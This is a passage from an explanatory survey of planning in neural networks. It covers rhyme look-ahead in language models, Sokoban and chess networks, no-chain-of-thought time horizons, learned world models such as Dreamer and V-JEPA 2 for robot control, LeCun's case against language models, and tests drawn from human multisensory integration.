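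The position of the change matters too. Suppose the first line of a poem ends in "fright". Altering the hidden state on that word will change the rhyme even in a model that does not plan ahead, because the model can still access that state when it reaches the end of the next line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. The internal representation must cause the model to produce the later word (forward planning) and to write the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

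### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

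When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". Changing these features at any position other than the line break had no effect on the last word. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem about moonlight continued "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

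The model didn't always prepare well for the new word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which does little to lead up to "green". Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The experiment is good evidence of planning in both of Hanna and Ameisen's senses, but only over a single line of verse.

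### Other language models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. They then took five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear", and patched the hidden states in all layers at one position from one line into the other. The table shows how often the model's second line switched to the other rhyme.

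| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In the large Qwen and Llama models, the probe detected information that had almost no effect on the rhyme. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another. Five pairs of lines is a small sample, though. They also caution that the hidden state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone has altered it.

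Hanna and Ameisen found how smaller Qwen3 models rhyme without much planning. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyme. Steering the rhyme features there made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words had, so the larger models showed forward planning but little or no backward planning.

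The same models can look ahead over shorter distances. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the word after that will be "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Strengthening them in cases the model had got wrong made "an" more likely.

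In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were able to steer both rhymes and answers to questions in advance in a range of models. According to Ma and Rui, however, Maar and colleagues too found that most open models up to 30 billion parameters keep information about the rhyme at the last word of the first line rather than moving it to the line break.

### Plans for pushing boxes

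Researchers have found much longer plans in a small network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network has 1.29 million parameters, and its three main layers run three times before each move. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without a separately trained predictor of what each move would do.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would enter it and which way a box would leave it. Together the predictions usually formed connected routes. The researchers then built 200 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. When they altered its hidden state to remove the short route and start the long one, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Similar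 changes made the network push a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in 4% to 34% of cases.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network on standard difficult levels. A probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Movements were easier to predict than to change. The probe for box movements had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 86, and the one for the player's movements scored 72. Altering the hidden state changed box movements as intended in 49% of cases, and the player's movements in only 7%.

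The network's plans become longer and more accurate if it has time to compute before its first move. Six extra rounds of computation raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network learned to gain this time by walking in circles at the start of a level.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's planning method from its weights. The network extends pieces of route forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a piece runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The weights also encode which square a push leads to, part of the function T(s, a) that every planner needs. The 2024 study had found no mechanism for choosing between plans, so finding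 one strengthens the evidence that the network searches.

The method also works to some extent beyond the training levels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the weights that extend routes 40% stronger.

### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. They used the network alone, which has to choose a move in a single pass. Their 22,500 puzzles each had one winning line, and they kept only puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

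Suppose White moves, Black replies and White moves again. A probe could identify White's second move with 92% accuracy from the network's activity in the starting position. The researchers then replaced the activity at that move's landing square with activity from a slightly altered board. On average, this was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity at the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, would have cut it only to about 37%.

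*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of White's fourth move, though the probe was much less accurate that far ahead. The network also processed alternative lines of play. Which components mattered depended heavily on the type of position, for example whether checkmate was near.

A network can look ahead and still choose a bad move, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it failed to look ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers shifted towards safer play, often rejecting a winning sacrifice. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

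### What GPT-6 Astra can do without writing

Nobody can easily examine the inside of the best commercial models in this way, but outsiders can test how much these models can do without written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies METR's time horizon measure to models that must answer immediately. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

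In September 2026 the researchers ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra. Their main estimate, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, comes from 31 tests with very short answers. They prompted the model to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimated its 50% horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. They had earlier forecast a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

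The estimate is uncertain because many of the tests were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the full set of 37. Without enough failures on long tasks, the fitted curve can't show the task length at which success drops to half. The curve for the 31 tests gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the range of the tests. The researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Removing the tests that were too easy gave 9 minutes.

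The estimate depends heavily on the number of imaginary tests. If they start at two hours, adding one gives a median estimate of 1.1 hours, while adding 20 gives 16 minutes. A commenter on the post questioned the assumption of complete failure, which has no direct evidence behind it. A separate estimate of 30 minutes by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the researchers' range, but it covers only mathematics.

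Even a reliable average would say little about planning, because the results vary so much by task.

| Test | Astra's accuracy | Median estimate of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 70% | 17 seconds |

The Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi, is the most direct test of planning here, though it tests planning over seconds rather than minutes. Progress has still been fast. GPT-5.5 scored 37% on the same puzzles and 34% on the chess puzzles.

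Astra can also use the extra computation that comes with processing filler text. Adding a count from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy in competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. Raschka, who writes about AI research, discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which would run the same layers several times before producing a token. The Sokoban network works in a similar way and plans better with more rounds, but the rumours are not evidence that Astra does the same.

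### One procedure or many?

The language models that researchers have examined seem to look only a short way ahead, using abilities learned for particular tasks. Hanna and Ameisen describe Qwen3's abilities as "piecemeal", with different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming. They suggest that models first learn to look ahead where doing so most reduces their training errors. That would explain why Qwen3 can prepare for "accountant" but not for a rhyme eight words away.

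The Sokoban network is a better candidate for a real planning procedure, since it extends routes, abandons bad ones and also works on a larger board. But the rules of Sokoban are built into its weights. A general planner must work with rules it has just received, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it solved planning tasks with scrambled names. Gemini could write out its reasoning, though, so it could have solved them without a general planning procedure inside the network. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 tests, but scores alone can't show whether one mechanism produced these broad gains.

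An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give a model puzzles with newly invented rules, require an immediate first move, and look for internal representations of the second and third moves. They could then alter the model's representation of what one later action does and check whether the first move changed accordingly. If it did, they could disable the components involved and test the model on chess, travel schedules and rhymes. If those components carry out a general planning procedure, disabling them should make the model worse at choosing sequences of actions in all of these tasks, while leaving it able to state what a single action does. If performance fell only on the invented puzzles, the researchers would have found another specialised form of look-ahead.

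## Planning with a learned model of the world

The Sokoban network learned to look ahead although nobody trained it to predict what a move would do. Other researchers deliberately train such a predictor and call it a world model. Like the function T(s, a), it gives the state that follows an action, but it learns from recordings instead of using written rules. This is useful outside puzzles, because nobody can write down in PDDL exactly what happens when a gripper closes on the rim of a cup.

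### The predict-and-choose loop

A robot with a world model can plan by comparing predicted futures. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the loop, which follows a design that LeCun published in 2022. For a robot arm with a camera, it works like this:

1. An encoder E turns the camera image o into a list of numbers, z₀ = E(o), that describes the present state.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of H actions. For each sequence, the world model P predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on: ẑ₁ = P(z₀, a₁), ẑ₂ = P(ẑ₁, a₂), up to ẑ_H.
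3. A cost function c scores each predicted state. Better states get lower scores.
4. The planner picks the sequence with the lowest total cost.
5. The arm carries out only the first action. The camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

In symbols, the planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise

C = c(ẑ₁) + c(ẑ₂) + … + c(ẑ_H).

Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning after every action lets the arm correct mistakes. If the cup slips, the next image shows the slip and the new plan starts from there.

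A larger H lets the planner account for later consequences, but it also makes the planner rely on predictions built on other predictions. Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from a cup, with a heavy box in between, and the cost is the distance left after each step. If the gripper goes over the box, the distances are 10, 6, 5 and 4 cm. If it pushes straight ahead, it gets stuck at 9 cm. The world model predicts the first route perfectly. For the second, it wrongly predicts that the box will start to slide, giving distances of 9, 8, 6 and 0 cm, which are off by 0, 1, 3 and 9 cm.

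| Steps ahead | Total cost, over the box | Straight ahead, actual | Straight ahead, predicted | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Straight ahead |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 17 | Over the box |
| 3 | 21 | 27 | 23 | Over the box |
| 4 | 25 | 36 | 23 | Straight ahead |

With a perfect model, looking ahead two or more steps always gives the right answer. With this learned model, one step is too few to show that the detour is worthwhile, and four steps are too many for the predictions to be reliable. Replanning may not help either, because after one useless push the model may again predict that the box is about to move. LeCun's complaint that small errors multiply in generated text therefore also applies to world models whenever they take their own predictions as input.

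### What should the model predict?

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, predicts only what its tree search uses to explore lines of play. For each move, it predicts the reward, the value of the resulting position (the total reward to expect from there on) and which replies look promising. Because the value estimates the reward from all later moves, the search can stop before the game ends. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program whose search used the rules of the game. But MuZero's training is tied to one reward, so training on chess doesn't encourage it to represent anything that doesn't affect who wins.

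The Dreamer systems use a world model to predict what the agent would observe, and they train a policy on those predictions. The policy is a network that picks an action directly from the current situation. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The algorithm still had to play the real game for up to 100 million steps.

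Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that Dreamer 4 learned the same task without playing the game. They first trained the world model on recorded video, only a small part of which needed a record of the player's actions. The policy then learned to imitate the recorded play, and finally improved by trial and error inside the model's predictions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, and it used 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI agent. Training from recordings is attractive for robotics because a half-trained policy can break things.

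Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but Dreamer 4 does not make a 20,000-step plan. It compares possible futures only during training, and when it plays, the policy picks each action without comparing any. The training also discounts later rewards by 0.3% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. The policy probably learned much of the long route by imitating players.

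LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract features of the future instead of its pixels. No model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model that has to produce every pixel spends much of its capacity trying. A JEPA can leave the leaves out. During training, an encoder E turns the visible part x of a video into features, and a predictor P uses them to predict the features of the hidden part y. Training minimises

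‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖,

where E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The copy is there to prevent collapse. An encoder that gave the same output for every video would make prediction perfect and useless, and the formula alone would reward it.

It is still unclear whether features work better than pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which a video model's features became informative about actions because the model was trained on prediction rather than on reconstructing images. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a structural advantage over models that generate images, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. But Dreamer 4 compresses each Minecraft frame with a network trained to reconstruct the pixels, and it predicts breaking blocks and using tools accurately enough for its predictions to be used in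 training. This may be because Minecraft's blocky graphics contain less useless detail than a real street.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The best-documented test of JEPA planning on a physical robot is from Meta, where LeCun worked at the time. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder with up to a billion parameters, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a human-controlled robot arm. Each clip included the arm's position and the gripper's state, but no task label or indication of success. The tests took place in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data.

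The user specifies the goal with a picture. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result has features close to those of the goal picture, so the cost is

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖,

and only the last predicted state counts. To find good actions, the planner samples 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new candidates around them and repeats this ten times. The table shows average success over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each. Octo is a robot model that imitates demonstrations.

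| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding the cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding the box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up the cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up the box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, the arm did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping it. With 20 trials per task, some of the difference may be chance, and the tasks also used different goal pictures.

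V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each action on one graphics card. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, which took four minutes per action with only a tenth as many candidates. In the laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison shows how slow it is to plan by generating video, but it is a weaker test of Cosmos's predictions because its planner had fewer candidates to choose from.

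In that comparison, both planners looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. For picking and placing, people supplied the order of the steps, such as grasping a cup before carrying it, and the program worked out how to move the arm. They gave the robot three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final arrangement. The program switched to the second picture after four actions and to the third after ten more.

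Assran and colleagues say longer plans are difficult because prediction errors grow and the number of possible action sequences increases exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### Planning at several levels of detail

A picture of the cup at its destination is little help in choosing the arm's first move. The arm may have to move away from the destination to fetch the cup, which makes the scene look less like the picture. A planner that only chooses moves that make the scene look more like the picture will never do this.

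*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) solves this with a second world model that predicts over longer stretches. During training, a network compresses each stretch of small movements into a few numbers, called a macro-action. The upper planner uses the second model to choose macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first intermediate state it predicts becomes the goal for the lower planner, which chooses the small movements. Both levels replan as new images arrive. The upper level produces the intermediate goals that people had to supply as images for V-JEPA 2, but it represents them as features.

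The table compares this method with a lower-level model of the same kind planning on its own. On the robot arm, both received only the final goal.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulated block pushing, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
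| Simulated block pushing, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Simulated mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

The robot results come from 50 trials for each object and 35 for the drawer. With human help, V-JEPA 2 had scored 80% on the cup and 65% on the box, so the upper level seems to have replaced most of that help, although the tests in the two studies weren't identical.

The researchers also measured how much less accurate the predictions became further into the future. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower model needed up to 16 predictions in a row, while the upper model needed one. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about a second and a half. The upper planner's success on the longest maze routes fell from 83% to 37% when it had to choose every small movement in a stretch instead of a macro-action that compressed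 them.

Both levels in that system describe the world with the same features, whereas *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own. In the paper's main test, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to find its way through a maze. The bottom level represents the position of every leg. Higher levels predict further ahead, where the legs' positions are unpredictable, and they lose most of that detail but still represent where the ant is. The planner succeeded in 18% of trials with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four.

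Two experiments help explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues kept the one-level planner but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's features, the best versions succeeded in 22% to 31% of trials. When they used three levels that all shared one set of features, the success rate was a little over half of the 73%. Splitting the task into stages and describing the goal more abstractly both helped, but neither alone produced the full gain. On the other tasks, the benefit of separate features was smaller or absent. Adding a third level made performance on the block-pushing task much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples.

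Real video exposed a problem with the JEPA principle itself, which is that what is easy to predict may not be what the planner needs. In the simulations the background was always the same, but in the robot recordings it changed from one to the next. Within each recording the background stayed still while the arm moved, so the background was easier to predict. The encoder therefore learned to represent the background and dropped the arm, which made the plans worthless. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a training objective that requires the features of two successive images to contain enough information to infer the action between them. With the fix, planning with two levels again worked better than with one, but this test only compared planned movements with those of a human operator, and no physical arm carried out the plans.

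*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) found that JEPA world models can also fail to represent velocity. In a still image, a ball rolling towards the edge of a table looks the same as one at rest. Giving position and motion separate features fixed the problem and improved planning. Slow planning is another obstacle, since H-JEPA tries 25 to 800 candidate sequences at every level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces the refinement with a network that proposes several sequences in one pass, and the planner picks the best.

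### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun argues for world models on the grounds that acting well requires predicting the consequences of actions, and that text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn to make those predictions. He concludes that language models are the wrong base for general intelligence.

The first premise goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry small models of reality in their heads and use them to try out alternatives. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) reports LeCun's version, that a system unable to foresee the effects of its own actions hardly deserves to be called an agent. The premise is hard to reject when stated this generally, but it leaves open where the prediction has to happen. Dreamer 4 predicts during training and then acts without looking ahead. The Sokoban network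 has no separate world model, yet its weights encode where a push leads. A robot model that takes instructions in words placed the cup in 68% of trials, against 70% for the two-level planner, although the robot model had far more training data. Consulting a separate world model before each action is apparently only one way to meet the requirement.

For the second premise, 蒋 gives the example of a glass knocked off a table. A chatbot responds with an essay on potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six answers that the glass breaks. This shows that chatbots are long-winded, but the chatbot's answer is also correct. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection is better. She says that language models make many mistakes on spatial questions, such as one about a map the user has uploaded.

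Mitchell's objection is about what the models can do, and it doesn't settle whether training on text causes their limitations. The leading models no longer learn from text alone, as LeCun acknowledges. They mostly lack experience of acting and seeing the results, and V-JEPA 2 suggests that a system may need surprisingly little of it. After training on a million hours of ordinary video, the system learned simple manipulation from 62 hours of robot recordings. It is not yet known whether so little would be enough for a harder task such as folding laundry.

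Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow from them alone, because a language model can be trained on other data or work alongside a world model. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters and got the best results for that size on several video question-answering tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest linking the top level of H-JEPA to language, so that users could describe a goal in words instead of supplying a picture.

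Models can also express predictions in words or code. In *ICPRL* (2026), a model receives an image of a physics puzzle and a proposed action, and returns a probability of success and a sentence about what will happen. The planner uses the probability to choose an action. It can also average the probability over slight variations of each action, which favours actions that would still work if the agent carried them out imprecisely. When a language model translates a request into PDDL for a classical planner, it writes a world model in code, because the action descriptions specify what each action changes.

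These predictions are coarse, though. Predicting that a cup will tip over helps a robot decide whether to push it, but not how many millimetres to move the gripper. LeCun's argument is therefore convincing against controlling a robot's movements with a model that has learned only from text, but much weaker against giving language models any part in a general system. Mitchell also doubts that a good internal model of physical reality would be enough for flexible intelligence, and complains that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks.

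### The taxi that lost its place

蒋 supports the case against language models with an experiment on taxi routes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The experiment tested whether a transformer trained only on directions would learn the street map behind them. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination in Manhattan, followed by a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". The map had 4,580 intersections. The models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and had never been trained on ordinary text, so the experiment tests the design behind language models rather than any actual chatbot.

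Nearly all the models' turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones chosen at random. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%.

They also tested the models on pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. Both routes should allow the same continuations, but the models often accepted a continuation after one and rejected it after the other. When the researchers drew a map from the routes a model produced, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

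The training data mattered a lot, though accounts of the experiment often omit this. A model trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random detours replaced half its turns, and 74% when they replaced three quarters. Random walks reach out-of-the-way streets and double back, so they include examples of what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest routes almost never do.

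In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's hidden state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict which intersection a legal move would lead to in 89% of cases. To test whether the model used this map, they altered its hidden state to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The model also encoded the direction of the destination. Without this information, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

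Most of the failures occurred because the model lost track of the taxi's position on the map. The model stores thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the current position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. In planning terms, the model has learned the effects of its actions but fails at state tracking.

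When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. That supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The original conclusion still holds for the models trained on shortest routes. In one of them, the same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections, and that model never completed a ride in the detour test.

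Beckmann and colleagues also compared two smaller random-walk models of equal size. One was trained only to predict the next turn, and the other was also trained to predict its own next internal state, an objective close to LeCun's idea of predicting features. The extra objective raised the score for predicting the next intersection from 82% to 95%, but raised success at detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

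## How people combine their senses, and the tests this suggests

The robot arms and simulated taxis above estimated their current state from little more than a camera image or a list of turns. People usually have several sources of evidence, which rarely agree exactly. For example, someone who looks at a wooden block while holding it gets two slightly different estimates of its height. Psychologists have a precise theory of how to combine such estimates, and their experiments can be repeated on machines.

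### Weighting each sense by its reliability

Suppose sight gives an estimate of 55 mm and touch gives 60 mm. Both are noisy. If the person judged the same block many times, the visual estimates would vary with a standard deviation of 1 mm and the estimates by touch with one of 2 mm. In the standard account, which Ghosh and Butler (2026) review in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, the best combination is a weighted average,

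x̂ = w_V x_V + w_T x_T,

where x_V and x_T are the estimates from vision and touch. Each weight is proportional to the inverse of the variance σ², the square of the standard deviation:

w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²), and w_T = 1 − w_V.

The variances here are 1 and 4, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 56 mm. Its variance is

σ² = σ_V² σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²) = 4/5,

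which gives a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm, better than either sense alone. A plain average of the two senses would have a standard deviation of 1.12 mm, worse than sight alone, so a second sense can do harm if it gets too much weight.

The weights come from minimising the variance of the average. For any weight w on sight, that variance is w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_T², which is smallest when wσ_V² = (1 − w)σ_T². This assumes that the two senses' errors are independent, that neither sense is biased, and that both measure the same thing.

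Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested this with judgments of height. They first measured how much people's judgments varied with sight alone and with touch alone. They then used the formulas to predict how the same people would judge with both senses, with no numbers left to adjust. To measure the weights, experimenters make the seen and felt heights differ slightly. In the example above, an answer of 56 mm implies a weight of 0.2 on touch. People behaved much as the formulas predicted, and they relied more on touch when the visual display was noisier. Sight often dominates touch because it is usually more precise, not because it has a fixed priority.

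People can benefit from having two senses without combining them. For example, they respond faster to a flash and a beep together than to either alone, but this would happen even if they processed the two signals independently and responded to whichever they detected first. If 30% of responses to the flash alone and 20% of responses to the beep alone come within a quarter of a second, independent processing predicts 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% for both together. Only a higher percentage suggests that the signals interact.

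### Do the signals share a cause?

Before combining signals from two senses, an observer has to judge whether they come from the same source. If a cook sees steam over the left burner and hears a hiss from the right one, averaging the two positions gives a spot between them, where nothing is happening. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) added this judgment to the theory in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*.

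Let c be the observer's prior belief that two signals share a source, before taking their positions into account. Let L₁ be how likely the observed positions are if they do, and L₂ how likely they are if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a common source is

p = cL₁ / (cL₁ + (1 − c)L₂).

The observer then estimates where the sound came from as

x̂ = p × (combined estimate) + (1 − p) × (estimate from hearing alone).

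This explains the ventriloquist effect, in which a voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. People locate things more precisely by sight than by hearing, so their combined estimate is close to the puppet. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 degrees for sight and 6 for hearing, which gives sight a weight of 0.9. Let c be 0.5, and suppose separate sources are equally likely to be anywhere in a 100-degree arc.

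| Distance between puppet and voice | Probability of a common source | Shift of the voice towards the puppet | Shift if the observer always combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 82% | 3.7° | 4.5° |
| 10° | 64% | 5.8° | 9° |
| 15° | 27% | 3.7° | 13.5° |
| 20° | 4% | 0.7° | 18° |

People show this gradual weakening too. According to the review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, they often combine signals partially at intermediate distances, which a rule of always combining them can't explain. *Assessing the Role of the ‘Unity Assumption’ on Multisensory Integration* reports that people with a higher prior c combine signals more, and that a person's prior stays stable over time in a given task.

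But not every effect of one sense on another depends on this judgment. Kayser and Heuer (2025), in *Perceived Multisensory Common Cause Relations Shape the Ventriloquism Effect*, asked participants on each trial whether a sound and a visual signal had a common cause. Their answers were related to the ventriloquist effect, but only marginally to its aftereffect, a shift in where people hear later sounds.

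When speech sounds and lip movements don't match, people can hear a syllable that matches neither. Many people who hear "ba" while watching someone mouth "ga" report hearing "da". This is the McGurk effect, which psychologists described in 1976. Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, showed one such clip to each of 44 Spanish speakers. Of these, 47.7% reported "da", 31.8% reported "ba" (the sound), 13.6% reported "ga" (the lip movement), and the rest reported "pa".

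### Matching what is seen to what was felt

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise the shapes by sight when they first gained vision. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested a version of this question on five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, within two days of eye surgery. Before surgery, the patients could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes.

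The patients examined a toy block and then chose it from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when both steps used touch and 92% when both used sight. When they felt a block and then had to recognise it by sight, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reported that three of them took the test again later, two within a week, and recognised the felt object about 80% of the time. They had no training in between, only ordinary experience of seeing.

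*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* discusses the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that the patients could have matched one picture to another by simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing the blocks as solid shapes. If so, they may have lacked a proper visual shape to compare with the felt one. The study is therefore better evidence about how quickly people learn to match sight with touch than about whether the two are linked at birth.

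### Four tests for a machine

These experiments suggest four questions to ask about a machine that takes in several modalities.

| Question | Experiment on people | Version for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Does it weigh sources by reliability? | Judge height by sight and touch | Blur one input and measure how far the answer moves towards the other |
| Does it decide which signals belong together? | Locate a sound near a visible object | Move the sound away from the object in space or time |
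| Does it detect conflict? | Ask whether a voice and a face have the same source | Change the soundtrack and ask whether it fits the picture |
| Does it transfer knowledge? | Recognise by sight an object known by touch | Teach a concept in one modality and test it in another |

Researchers need separate tests for deciding which signals belong together and for detecting conflicts between them. A system could correctly ignore an unrelated sound without being able to report the mismatch, or notice a mismatch and still give the wrong answer.

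### How models weigh their sources

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models images and text descriptions of the same thing, such as a marker on a line or a path through a maze. They compared each model's answers from both inputs together with the best weighted average of its answers from the image alone and the text alone. The most accurate models made errors no larger than people's, but they didn't always combine the inputs well. GPT-5 Mini read the maze descriptions almost perfectly and the images much less accurately, so it should have relied almost entirely on the text, but it gave the image too much weight.

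Llama-4 Maverick did better than the supposedly optimal average. This is possible because the formula gives the best average of two finished estimates, but a model that receives both inputs at once can use one to interpret the other. For instance, it might use a text description to decide which part of a blurred line to examine.

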